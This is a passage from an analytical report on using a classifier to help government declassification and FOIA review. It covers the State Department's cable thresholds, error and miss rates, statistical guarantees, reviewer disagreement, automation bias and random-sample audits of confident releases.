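| Share exempt | 0.71% | about 5.8% | 81.43% | 3.47% |

The classifier made confident decisions on 49,590 cables, or 63.56%, and 510 of those decisions were wrong. The slide gives this as an accuracy of 98.97%, with errors in 0.71% of the releases and 18.57% of the withholdings.

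The classifier would have released 346 of the about 2,707 exempt cables that reviewers had chosen to protect, a miss rate of 12.8%. No one would have read those 346 before release unless the quality-control sample happened to include them. The classifier confidently withheld 719 of the exempt cables, or 27%, and left the remaining 61% to reviewers.

Reviewers would have had to read about 17 cables in the middle band to find each exempt one. The band covers scores from 0.01 to 0.90, so many of the "unsure" cables are very probably releasable. Reviewing the band is still worthwhile if preventing one wrongful release is worth more than the effort of 17 reviews.

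The slide compares the classifier's accuracy of 98.97% with a baseline of 96.53%, the accuracy of declassifying every cable unread. But the baseline covers all 78,023 cables, while the classifier's figure covers only the 49,590 that were easiest for it to classify. Declassifying those 49,590 unread would have exposed 1,065 exempt cables (346 + 719), for an accuracy of 97.85%. On the same cables, then, the classifier's advantage is 1.1 percentage points rather than 2.4.

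Comparing the classifier with random selection gives a better measure of what it achieved. Among 48,707 cables picked at random, about 1,690 would have been exempt. The classifier's selection contained 346, about 80% fewer. The classifier therefore separates safer cables from riskier ones, though this is hard to see from the accuracy figure.

The scores above 0.90 were too high. If they had been calibrated, each of those cables would have had less than a 10% chance of being releasable, so at most about 88 of the 883 withholdings should have been wrong. Reviewers disagreed with 164, far more than chance could explain. State had resampled its training data, which inflates scores.

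For the low scores, the observed rate of 0.71% is below the 1% that a calibrated threshold of 0.01 would allow, but far higher than it should be if resampling inflated these scores too. With the 5% sampling rate used as an example earlier, a score of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of 0.05%, and the observed rate is 14 times that. The slides don't give State's resampling rate or say whether the team corrected the scores, and reviewers' mistakes could account for some of the 346 disagreements. Either way, the error count is better evidence about the threshold than the score of 0.01 itself.

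### What the test implies about cost

The counts also show whether the thresholds were worth using. Reading the middle band and checking every confident withholding, as State did for the 1998 cables, would have required 28,433 + 883 = 29,316 reviews and resulted in 346 wrongful releases. The table compares this policy with two simpler ones, using three different weights for a wrongful release. Weights and totals are measured in reviews. The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and leaves out the quality-control sample.

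| Price of one wrongful release | Release everything unread | Use State's thresholds | Review everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 27,070 | 32,776 | 78,023 |
| 100 reviews | 270,700 | 63,916 | 78,023 |
| 500 reviews | 1,353,500 | 202,316 | 78,023 |

Of the three, State's thresholds give the lowest combined burden of reading and errors when the harm of a wrongful release is equivalent to about 12 to 141 reviews. The upper figure is the 48,707 reviews saved divided by the 346 errors. If the harm is equivalent to 100 reviews, the thresholds reduce reading by 62% but the combined burden by only 18%, because the errors offset most of the saving. Someone who thinks the harm of a typical wrongful release is equivalent to 500 reviews should reject these thresholds and either choose a stricter one or read everything.

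At the upper end, the same arithmetic supports checking the withholdings. Leaving them unchecked would have avoided 883 reviews but left 164 wrongful withholdings uncorrected, or 5.4 reviews avoided per error. A threshold of 0.90 implies that each such error is as bad as 10 reviews, so the checks were worthwhile.

### The documents nearest the threshold

To compare many thresholds, an agency can sort its test documents by score, release them in order starting from the lowest, and record the error rate as it goes. Plotting the error rate against the share of documents released gives a risk–coverage curve. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses the same curve with accuracy in place of error.

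State's counts give three points on such a curve. Releasing the lowest-scoring 62.4% of the cables gives an error rate of 0.71%. Releasing all but the 883 highest-scoring cables (98.9% of the total) gives about 2.6%, and releasing everything gives 3.47%. The curve usually rises because each step adds documents riskier than those already released.

The error rate of the whole pile is therefore lower than the error rate at its edge. An invented collection of 100,000 documents below a threshold of 0.01 shows the difference:

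| Score | Documents | Sensitive | Share sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.002 | 60,000 | 60 | 0.10% |
| 0.002 to 0.005 | 24,000 | 84 | 0.35% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 16,000 | 120 | 0.75% |
| All | 100,000 | 264 | 0.26% |

The top slice holds 16% of the documents but 45% of the sensitive ones, so sending it to reviewers would cut wrongful releases nearly in half. The overall rate of 0.26% does not show this concentration.

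An agency can easily confuse two kinds of 1% limit. Under the cost rule, the limit applies to each document, so no document with a higher probability of being exempt is released unread. A 1% limit on the average error rate is much looser. State's released cables had an error rate of 0.71%, so the department could have released about 2,950 more cables with the middle band's average exemption rate of 5.8% before the overall rate reached 1%. About 170 of those cables would have been released wrongly.

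Stehle and colleagues write that the team determined thresholds "with a test error rate of 1%", which suggests that State used an average. The slide's combined error rate of 1.03% is also an average over both kinds of error, so it would have been the same if all 510 errors had been wrongful releases. Setting a separate error limit for each threshold avoids this problem. The classifier's confidence also differs between the two decisions, which Stehle and colleagues give as a reason for having two thresholds.

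### Guaranteeing an error limit

A low error rate in a test may be luck, especially if the team tried many thresholds and kept the one that looked best. Statistical methods can allow for this and give a threshold that, with a stated probability, keeps the true error rate below a chosen limit. One of them, a simple form of a procedure called Learn then Test, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the documents awaiting a decision, and have reviewers label all of it. Keep these documents out of the training data.
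2. Choose an error limit, such as 1%, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
3. Before looking at the labels, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
4. For the strictest, count the sampled documents that score below it (n) and the sensitive ones among them (k). Calculate how likely it would be to find k or fewer if the true error rate were exactly 1%.
5. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes. Move on to the next. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

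The probability in step 4 comes from the binomial distribution. With a limit of α, it is the sum of C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i documents out of n. An invented sample of 2,000 documents might give these results:

| Threshold | Documents below it | Sensitive | Probability if the true rate were 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 700 | 1 | 0.7% | pass |
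| 0.005 | 1,000 | 3 | 1.0% | pass |
| 0.01 | 1,200 | 5 | 2.0% | pass |
| 0.02 | 1,350 | 9 | 13.4% | fail |

The agency would use a threshold of 0.01. The next threshold fails even though only 0.67% of the documents below it were sensitive, because a collection with a true rate of 1% would produce a result that good about one time in seven. Small samples can't pass, because n must be at least 299 even if none of the documents below the threshold are sensitive, and at least 473 if one is.

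The guarantee depends on testing the thresholds in a fixed order. The procedure can end on a threshold whose true error rate is above 1% only if the first such threshold on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding candidates doesn't raise that limit, so the agency can list as many as it likes. If it tested them in any order and picked the best, each additional candidate would be another chance for a threshold with too high an error rate to pass by luck.

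State's 1997 figures would pass easily. A true rate of 1% would produce about 487 exempt cables among the 48,707, and there were 346. But the result would apply only to cables like those from 1997, which reviewers had already finished. A guarantee for the 1998 cables would have required a random sample of them. State's reviewers did read such a sample, but the data scientists used it to retrain the model, so it could not have supported a guarantee.

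The guarantee also depends on the labels, because the procedure only limits disagreement with the reviewers who labeled the sample. If they overlooked half of the sensitive documents below the threshold, the true rate could be 2% despite a guaranteed limit of 1%. Reusing the sample breaks the guarantee too. A team that dislikes the result, adjusts the classifier and tests it again on the same documents is once again choosing the luckiest attempt.

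Even when the guarantee holds, a limit on the release error rate does not limit the miss rate. The agency can limit the miss rate in the same way, by checking how many of the sensitive documents in the sample fall below the threshold, but this takes more labeling. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the sample must contain at least 29 sensitive documents, with none of them below the threshold. At a base rate of 2%, finding 29 means labeling about 1,450 documents. A classifier with a miss rate like the 12.8% in State's test would have at most a 5% chance of passing this check, however large the sample was.

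### Passing uncertain cases between models

Recent work applies these ideas to language models, usually ones that judge which of several answers people would prefer. The aim is to let the model decide only when it is likely to agree with a human. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) tested what happens when a user trusts the model's stated confidence. The target was 85% agreement, so GPT-4 decided whenever its confidence was at least 0.85, which would be the right threshold if its scores were perfectly calibrated. Across many random splits of the data, its decisions never reached 85% agreement on two of the four datasets, and reached it only some of the time on a third.

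Methods that set the threshold from labeled examples did better. The best results came from combining a separately trained estimate of confidence with a cascade, in which a small model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one. On one dataset, the smaller models handled most of the cases. This suggests that an agency could use a model on its own machines for the first pass, leaving fewer documents for a larger model and then for people. But choosing between two chatbot answers is a different task from recognizing a state secret, and 85% agreement would be far too low for deciding what to release.

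If each of two models in a cascade keeps its error rate below 1% on the documents it decides, the combined rate is below 1% too. But each model's guarantee can fail, and if the chance of that is 5% for each, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%. An agency that wants 5% overall has to require a lower chance of failure for each model.

Threshold methods also rely on the model's agreement with human reviewers rising with its confidence, which can fail when the model has more than two options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) addresses this problem. Its method uses a labeled sample to narrow the options to a shortlist that very probably contains the human choice. The model then picks one from the shortlist or abstains. State's cables need only one yes-or-no score, but a FOIA tool that had to choose among nine exemptions would face this kind of problem.

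### Which documents the errors fall on

The overall error rate can fall while errors on one kind of document become more common. Jones and colleagues found this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They trained ordinary classifiers, let them abstain when their confidence was low, and compared the accuracy for different groups. Average accuracy rose on every dataset as the classifiers abstained more. The least accurate group usually improved less than the others, and in one dataset its accuracy fell.

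The cause was often a shortcut in the training data. One X-ray classifier had to detect fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. Most patients with fluid in the training images had a tube or another device, so a classifier could do well by detecting the device. It would then miss the fluid in patients with no tube, who may not have been treated yet. Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help these patients, because the classifier gives its wrong answers high confidence scores.

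A classifier can learn similar shortcuts from cables. If nearly all the cables on fisheries in the training years were harmless, it may learn to associate fisheries with release and give a low score to the one cable in which a minister discusses a secret deal over fishing rights.

Jones and colleagues let a classifier skip half of the cases in a dataset of sentence pairs, where the task was to say whether one sentence follows from the other. Accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap between them widened from 12 points to 20. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more.

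Suppose, for example, that the classifier gets 40 of 100 documents in some group right. It then abstains on the less confident cases, leaving 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy drops from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric, well-behaved distributions of confidence, abstaining raises accuracy on a group if the classifier was right more than half the time before abstaining, and lowers it if the classifier was right less than half the time.

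State's 1997 test allows one comparison of this kind, between exempt and declassified cables. The classifier's confident decisions were right 99.7% of the time for declassified cables (48,361 of 48,525), but only 67.5% of the time for exempt cables, which reviewers had protected (719 of 1,065). The overall accuracy of 98.97% almost entirely reflects the declassified cables, which outnumber the exempt ones by 46 to 1 among the confident decisions.

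As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to do as well as possible on whichever group they currently did worst on, instead of on average. These classifiers started with similar accuracy across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group, although small gaps remained on two datasets. The method requires someone to label the groups in the training data, so it can't protect a group that nobody thought to label.

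An agency whose records carry subject tags could at least calculate the release error rate for each subject and set a lower threshold for subjects where the rate is high. But if State's 346 wrongful releases were spread evenly over 100 subjects, each would have three or four, too few to tell whether a subject's error rate is really high or only high by chance. The agency would have to group related subjects, or send all records on the subjects it worries about to reviewers, whatever their score.

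## What human reviewers are sent, and how often they err

Under the State Department's thresholds, the classifier left 47,218 of the 121,536 cables from 1998 undecided, according to Charlston's article for the American Historical Association. Reviewers had to read those and the 1,427 that the classifier proposed to withhold, which together made up the harder 40% of the collection. Before 2023, reviewers spent most of their day on easy cables, so error rates from those years probably understate how often reviewers err on the harder ones.

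### What is in the queue

Many cables reach the queue because their content is ambiguous. *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, by McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, gives examples from British practice. A reviewer may have to find out whether a person named in a document is still alive, or whether the information is already public. A director's salary is often public knowledge, while an ordinary employee's usually counts as private. These questions depend on facts outside the document, so a classifier given only the text can't settle them.

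Other cables contain another agency's classified information. State's reviewer has to spot it and refer the cable to that agency. If the reviewer misses it, the agency is never consulted. State has long used Boolean searches, which combine search terms with AND, OR and NOT, to help reviewers find such passages.

Documents in unfamiliar formats don't reliably score in the middle band, so an agency needs a rule that sends entire document types to human reviewers whatever their scores. Cables have kept a fairly consistent layout over the years, but email and its attachments have much less structure. A single email thread may contain messages from several agencies, and a spreadsheet may contain hardly any sentences.

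Withholding also takes more work than releasing. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) lists what a British reviewer must record for a sensitive document: the kind of sensitivity, the passages it applies to, and a written justification. The department must then apply to a governing body to keep the material closed. A reviewer who is behind schedule therefore has a practical reason to release a document when in doubt.

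### Order, grouping and specialists

The best order of review depends on what happens to unread documents. Unread cables generally lose their classification at the 25-year deadline, so State's reviewers should start with the highest-scoring cables. Suppose a queue of 1,000 cables contains 58 sensitive ones, and reviewers have time to read only 600. If they read in random order, about 23 sensitive cables will be among the 400 they don't reach. If the scores rank the cables well enough that the lowest-scoring 400 contain only 8 sensitive ones, reading the highest-scoring cables first prevents about 15 more wrongful releases than reading in random order.

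Under FOIA, an unread document stays closed, so it makes sense to start with documents that are probably harmless. An agency can then release more of them per hour. In *Identifying Latent Relationship Information in Documents for Efficient and Effective Sensitivity Review*, Narvala (2024) found that ranking groups of documents by their predicted sensitivity increased the number that reviewers could release in a fixed time.

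Narvala also tested whether grouping similar documents helps reviewers. Forty-two participants each reviewed 40 passages of about 73 words. They read 20 in random order and 20 that a clustering program had grouped by similarity, with five sensitive passages in each set. The groups roughly matched subjects such as the Middle East, commerce and crime. Participants read the grouped passages faster and were no less accurate. The passages were much shorter than most government documents, so the gain may differ for full cables.

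Sorting documents into threads, which follow one event or discussion over time, improved both speed and accuracy in another of Narvala's experiments. This makes sense for diplomatic records, where one message may refer to "our contact" and another, a week later, may name the person who attended the meeting. A reviewer who reads both can see that the first helps to identify a source. But a reviewer who misunderstands the subject may repeat the mistake throughout the thread.

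An agency can also match documents to reviewers. Narvala's program learned which kinds of documents interested each reviewer and recommended groups accordingly, which again improved speed and accuracy. For declassification, knowledge matters more than interest. A specialist in nuclear negotiations may recognize a sensitive detail that looks like routine technical language to anyone else. But if the agency has only one such specialist, all the documents sent to that person have to wait their turn.

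### When the queue outgrows the staff

If the classifier still leaves reviewers 40% of the cables in 2030, they will have about 260,000 to read, more than twice the entire 1998 collection. The classifier would save 60% of the labor, but reviewers would have more to read than they did before it existed.

To bring human review back down to 121,536 cables, State would have to take nearly 140,000 out of the queue. It could improve the classifier or change the rules about what needs review. Charlston reports that the department has already waived its authority to review certain types of information, and that risk-based methods more than doubled the productivity of paper review. Widening the thresholds would be easier than either, since it only means changing a number. If 2% of the extra cables released this way were exempt, State would wrongly release about 2,800 more cables.

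Reviewers can also respond to the pressure by reading faster. This may do as much harm as a looser threshold, and it is harder to notice because a hurried decision looks the same in the file as a careful one, whereas a new threshold leaves a record that an inspector can question. To keep its error limit, an agency has to plan its staffing around that limit and, if the staff aren't available, extend the deadline where the law allows.

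### How often trained reviewers agree

Two reviewers can agree by chance, especially if both release nearly everything. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two reviewers.

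In Baron and colleagues' study, Baron and a second FOIA lawyer made the same privilege decision on 372 of 447 paragraphs, or 83%. Baron marked 166 as privileged and the second lawyer marked 229, so they would have agreed on about 50% by chance. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out to about 0.67.

| Reviewers | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two FOIA lawyers | 447 paragraphs | 0.67 |
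| British expert reviewers, two per document | 150 documents | 0.55 |
| British expert reviewers, four per document | 50 documents | 0.44 |
| Eight trained non-experts | 20 documents | 0.41 |

The British figures come from McDonald and colleagues, who took the two expert figures from their own earlier research. The rows show that even experts often disagree about sensitivity, but they can't be used to rank reviewers by skill, because the material and the rules differed.

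When sensitive documents are rare, two reviewers can have high raw agreement and still disagree about many of them. Suppose both read the same 1,000 documents and each marks 20 as sensitive, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 980 documents, or 98%, although each left unmarked half of the documents the other marked. Their kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is 0.49.

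Many of the lawyers' disagreements concerned talking points, the notes that officials use when they announce a policy. In 2018, one federal judge in Washington held that the deliberative process privilege can protect such notes, while another warned that this would make many important public statements exempt from FOIA. The two lawyers discussed and resolved all 75 disputed paragraphs. Baron changed his mind on 60 and his colleague on 15.

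Baron initially missed about a quarter of the paragraphs that he and his colleague finally agreed were privileged, and his colleague missed about 2%. Baron's misses came largely from an unsettled legal question rather than carelessness, so reading more slowly would probably have changed little. A written rule on talking points could have settled many of the disputes at once.

Disagreement between reviewers matters less when the aim is only to compare two systems. McDonald and colleagues cite work by the information-retrieval researcher Ellen Voorhees, who found that search systems kept much the same ranking even when the people judging documents' relevance to a request disagreed substantially. But setting a release threshold requires an actual error rate, such as 0.7%, and that figure can change a great deal when another reviewer supplies the labels.

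### What a classifier's suggestion does to reviewers

McDonald and colleagues tested whether a classifier's suggestions help people review government documents. They recruited eight people who knew the British freedom of information law and had a background in politics or international relations. After an hour of training and some practice, each participant reviewed three batches of 20 documents for personal information and material that could harm international relations. Each batch contained five sensitive documents. The researchers treated a government expert's earlier judgment of each document as correct.

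Participants reviewed one batch without predictions. In another, they saw predictions from a simulated classifier that found three of the five sensitive documents and correctly cleared 12 of the 15 harmless ones. McDonald and colleagues chose that level of accuracy to match published sensitivity classifiers. In the third batch, every prediction matched the expert's judgment. The researchers varied the order of the batches between participants and didn't tell them how accurate the predictions were.

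| Totals for all eight participants | No predictions | Realistic classifier | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents found | 13 of 40 (33%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Harmless documents cleared | 82 of 120 (68%) | 96 of 120 (80%) | 93 of 120 (78%) |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Words per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two success rates, so a coin toss would score about 0.50. Participants without help did no better. The realistic classifier raised their balanced accuracy by 38% and their speed by 72%, which cuts the time for a 500-word document from more than three minutes to a little under two. On the F2 score, which gives more weight to finding sensitive documents, only the gain from perfect predictions was statistically significant.

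McDonald and colleagues conclude that governments could hire less experienced reviewers, give them a classifier's predictions, and save the experts for riskier documents. The results support this only weakly. The realistic classifier alone would have found 24 of the 40 sensitive documents and cleared 96 of the 120 harmless ones. Participants who saw its predictions found 23 and cleared 96, which was much better than they did without predictions but no better than the classifier alone. They still missed 42% of the sensitive documents.

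The participants also saw a confidence score beside each prediction. They tended to agree with the classifier more when the score was high, but none of the differences between individual confidence levels was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The scores had no significant effect on the participants' speed. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, checking only that they looked credible, so a high score didn't mean a prediction was more likely to be right. The experiment therefore can't show how reviewers would respond to a well-calibrated score.

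Participants worked about 95 words per minute faster when they agreed with a prediction than when they disagreed. Part of the difference may come from the documents, since confusing ones are slower to read and easier to dispute. But the difference also gives a reviewer with a daily quota a reason to accept the machine's predictions.

### Accepting the machine's answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. McDonald and colleagues didn't report how often participants accepted a wrong prediction. The realistic classifier gave each person five wrong predictions, or 40 in total, and the published accuracy rates are consistent with participants accepting anywhere from 0 to 33 of them.

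Comparing batches gives a rough estimate of the effect of a wrong prediction. When every prediction was right, participants found 85% of the sensitive documents. If they did equally well on the 24 that the realistic classifier correctly flagged, they found about 20 of those and about 3 of the 16 that it wrongly called harmless, or roughly 16%. Without any predictions, participants found 33%, so a false "not sensitive" may have halved their chance of noticing a problem. The batches contained different documents and the numbers are tiny, so the effect still needs a proper test.

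Other evidence suggests that participants did not simply copy the classifier's predictions. Even when every prediction was correct, participants rejected 33 of 160, about one in five, and nobody agreed with all of them. The researchers had warned participants that the classifier could be wrong, told them to read each document in full, and required them to highlight the sensitive text before accepting a "sensitive" prediction.

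Having reviewers highlight sensitive text helps guard against false alarms, because a reviewer who finds nothing to highlight has a reason to doubt the classifier. It doesn't guard against a false "not sensitive" label, which a reviewer can accept with no effort. This matters for the quality-control sample of confident releases, because the classifier has called every document in it releasable, and a reviewer who knows that can agree without finding anything.

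The check on State's proposed withholdings has the opposite weakness, because the reviewer already knows that the classifier has proposed withholding the cable and may settle for the first passage that could justify an exemption. In the 1997 test, 18.57% of these proposals conflicted with earlier human decisions. If reviewers who saw the proposals disagreed with a much smaller share, one possible explanation would be that they deferred to the classifier.

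### Looking for something rare

People also become less likely to notice a target when they seldom find one. The effect is best known from visual search experiments, such as those in which participants look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When few images contain a weapon, participants miss a larger share of the weapons. They tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting a find. Tests with radiologists have given mixed results.

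Unlike someone scanning an image, a reviewer who reads every line can't end the search early, and an expert may recognize the name of a source even if such names rarely appear. But after 200 harmless cables, a doubtful sentence in the next one may seem harmless too.

In the British experiment, one document in four was sensitive. In the 1997 test, reviewers had exempted about one in 17 of the cables in the middle band and one in 141 of those the classifier released with high confidence. A sample of 500 of those releases would contain about three or four sensitive cables. If reviewers miss a larger share of sensitive documents when such documents are rare, as people do with targets in visual search, they will miss the largest share in the sample meant to uncover the classifier's mistakes, and the classifier will look safer than it is.

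### Choosing between the model and the reviewer

The thresholds described earlier send a document to a person when the classifier is uncertain. This assumes that the person will do better, and the British results show that the assumption can fail. *Learning to defer* is a machine-learning method that drops it. A program called a router estimates how likely both the model and the reviewer are to be wrong about a particular document, and sends it to the reviewer only when

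cost of review + expected cost of the reviewer's errors < expected cost of the model's errors

Suppose a document has a 5% chance of being sensitive. As before, a wrongful release counts as much as 100 reviews and a wrongful withholding as much as 10. The first reviewer in this table misses 20% of sensitive documents and wrongly withholds 2% of the others, which are the invented rates used earlier. The second misses 67.5% and wrongly withholds 31.7%, which are the rates of the British participants who reviewed without predictions.

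| Decision | Review | Expected wrongful release | Expected wrongful withholding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release unread | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Reliable reviewer | 1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Unaided participant | 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 7.4 |

The document should go to the reliable reviewer. If only the unaided participant were available, releasing it unread would have a lower expected loss than having it reviewed, because review by that participant is worthwhile only when the chance that the document is sensitive exceeds about 12%. This is a reason to find a better reviewer rather than to release the document, but it shows how much the lower threshold depends on who reviews the document.

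To train the router, data scientists need the text of each past document, the correct decision, and the decision that a reviewer actually made. They then adjust the router to make the weighted total of errors and reviews over all the documents as low as possible. Unlike a threshold on the score alone, the router can learn that general reviewers often miss sensitive details about nuclear talks, and send those cables to a specialist. It can also learn that the classifier makes confident mistakes about fishing rights, and send those cables to people even when their scores are low.

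State's ordinary review records wouldn't be enough to train a router, because they contain only one human decision per cable, which the data scientists treated as correct. Training on these records would compare each reviewer's decision with itself, so every reviewer's measured error rate would be zero. The agency would first need a set of documents that several people had judged independently, with a senior reviewer ruling on disagreements. The set would need enough sensitive documents in each subject to measure how often each reviewer misses them, and the agency would need new measurements when staff change.

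McDonald and colleagues warn in their 2019 essay that an audit could trace a classifier's biases back to individual reviewers, and they call for assurances that the data won't harm the reviewers. That concern would be more pressing if a router kept an error rate for every reviewer.

### Ways to catch reviewers' errors

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to hide the classifier's decision until the reviewer has recorded their own. In the British experiment, however, participants without predictions worked at 58% of the speed they reached with the realistic classifier, and found fewer sensitive documents. Hiding the prediction therefore makes most sense when testing the classifier. For an ordinary middle-band decision, showing the prediction may help more than it harms, at least with inexperienced reviewers.

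A reviewer who opens a batch labeled "confident releases" knows what the classifier decided, even if the score isn't on the screen. An agency can hide the prediction by mixing these releases with other documents, which also makes sensitive cables more common in the batch. If it combines 500 confident releases with 1,000 middle-band cables, and the proportions match the 1997 test, about 4% of the batch will be sensitive, compared with 0.7% of the confident releases alone. The agency must record which group each cable came from so that it can still calculate a separate error rate for the releases.

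Supervisors can measure reviewers' accuracy by planting documents whose correct treatment is already settled, without telling the reviewer which they are. If a reviewer misses 10 of 50 planted sensitive documents, the estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 34%. Fifty cases therefore give only a rough estimate, and estimates for individual subjects would be rougher. The planted documents must resemble the rest of the batch and be new to the reviewer. They test only for kinds of sensitivity that somebody has already recognized.

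Double review, in which two people read the same document independently, can catch kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to test for. If each reviewer misses 20% of sensitive documents and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. But reviewers with the same training often make the same mistakes. If both believe that talking points can never be privileged, the second will repeat the first one's mistake. Double review also doubles the labor, and if either reviewer can block a release, it increases wrongful withholdings. An agency could limit second readings to high-risk subjects, a random sample, and cases where the first reviewer disagrees with the classifier.

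When a requester appeals under FOIA, a different reviewer, often a lawyer, looks again at what the agency withheld. According to Baron and colleagues, this second review often goes paragraph by paragraph, while the first tends to treat the document as a whole. Appeals can correct wrongful withholdings but don't catch wrongful releases, because nobody appeals when an agency releases too much.

Adjudication settles the disagreements these checks reveal. The adjudicator should see the reasons on each side, but not which decision came from the classifier or a senior colleague, since knowing this could bring back the deference that blind review was meant to remove. If the same question recurs, as it did with talking points, the adjudicator should write a general rule and apply it to earlier decisions too. But adjudicators normally see only disputed documents. When both lawyers had marked a paragraph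 as releasable, they didn't discuss it again, so any mistake they shared stayed in the final labels.

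## Checking a random sample of confident decisions

Second readings, planted documents and adjudication all concern documents that somebody reads. Nobody reads most of the confident releases, and data about other documents cannot show how many of those releases are sensitive. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any process in which a program chooses what people will read. The proof compares two imaginary collections in which the documents people read are identical. The unread documents are all sensitive in one collection and could all be harmless in the other. Reviewers would produce the same records for both, so no calculation based on those records can distinguish the two collections.

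An agency could extrapolate from the middle band instead of checking a sample, but it would have to assume that low scores are trustworthy, and the check exists because they may not be. Under that assumption, if 6% of the middle band is sensitive and the share falls as the score falls, a sensible guess is that the share below the threshold is very low.

Reading the releases that look suspicious doesn't give an error rate either. It will probably find more errors per hour than random checking, but nobody knows how many remain among the releases that didn't look suspicious. In a random sample, every release has the same chance of selection, so the sample represents the rest. The agency has to finalize the classifier and thresholds first, then score the whole batch and have a computer pick at random from the full list of releases. If it took the first 1,500 on the list, they might all come from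 one embassy or one month.

### Three errors in 1,500

Suppose a classifier confidently releases 100,000 documents. Reviewers check 1,500 of them at random and find that 3 are sensitive. The agreement rate is 99.8% and the estimated release error rate is 0.2%, which would mean about 200 sensitive documents in the batch. Another random sample of 1,500 could easily have contained one error or six, so the agency also needs a range for the estimate.

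The exact binomial interval, which statisticians also call the Clopper–Pearson interval, consists of the rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. It uses the same binomial formula as the earlier test for choosing a threshold. With k errors found in n checks, the 95% limits are:

- **Upper limit:** the rate p at which k or fewer errors would turn up 2.5% of the time.
- **Lower limit:** the rate p at which k or more errors would turn up 2.5% of the time.

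For 3 errors in 1,500 checks, the 95% confidence limits are 0.04% and 0.58%, or about 40 and 580 sensitive documents in the batch of 100,000. At a true rate of 0.58%, a sample this size would contain 8.7 errors on average, and only one sample in 40 would contain 3 or fewer. An agency that needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5% chance of error on that side, which lowers the limit to 0.52%, or about 520 documents.

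The size of the batch hardly affects the range for the error rate. Three errors in 1,500 checks would give the same 0.04% to 0.58% if the batch held a million documents, but that would mean 400 to 5,800 sensitive documents. A rule such as "check 2% of every batch" therefore gives a much less precise estimate for small batches than for large ones. If the sample is a substantial part of the batch, batch size does matter, and a formula based on the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for drawing without replacement, gives a narrower range.

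Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, warn lawyers about a common misreading of the margin of error in such samples. Many protocols call for about 2,400 documents because a standard calculator gives a 2% margin of error for that sample size. That margin is 2% of the whole collection, not of the quantity being estimated, so in the batch of 100,000 it would be 2,000 documents around an estimate of 200. The true margin is smaller when errors are rare, but nobody can calculate it until reviewers have read the sample.

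### How many documents to check

If the true error rate is p, one check finds nothing wrong with probability 1 − p, and n checks find nothing wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation is called the *rule of three*, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If reviewers had found no errors in 1,500 checks, the error rate could still have been as high as 0.2%, or 200 documents in the batch. For a sample of 1,600 with no errors, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.19%. Grossman and Cormack give 0.23% because they use the upper end of a two-sided interval.

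Solving the same equation for n gives the sample size needed to rule out a rate of p:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

This is the minimum, and it is enough only if reviewers find no errors in the sample. The table gives the number of checks needed at 95% confidence, rounded to the nearest ten, by the number of errors found.

| Rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
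| 1% | 300 | 470 | 770 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,550 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,370 | 3,870 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,740 | 7,750 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a limit on how much reading a cleverer method could save. A simple random sample needs about 2,950 checks without an error to show that the batch of 100,000 contains fewer than 100 sensitive documents. They prove that under any method with the same 5% risk of wrongly passing a batch, and a 95% chance of passing one with no sensitive documents, reviewers must read at least 900 of the releases on average when the batch has no sensitive documents. This holds even if each document is chosen based on earlier results and reviewers also read every document outside the batch. Less reading is possible only if the method relies on an assumption about how errors relate to scores.

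### From the error rate to the miss rate

An upper limit of 0.58% sounds reassuring, but the miss rate also depends on how many sensitive documents there were in total. Suppose reviewers found another 1,500 in the middle band and among the confident withholdings. (That this equals the sample size is a coincidence.) If the released batch contains x sensitive documents, then

miss rate = x ÷ (x + 1,500)

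| Sensitive documents released | Release error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (lower limit) | 0.04% | 3% |
| 200 (best estimate) | 0.2% | 12% |
| 580 (upper limit) | 0.58% | 28% |

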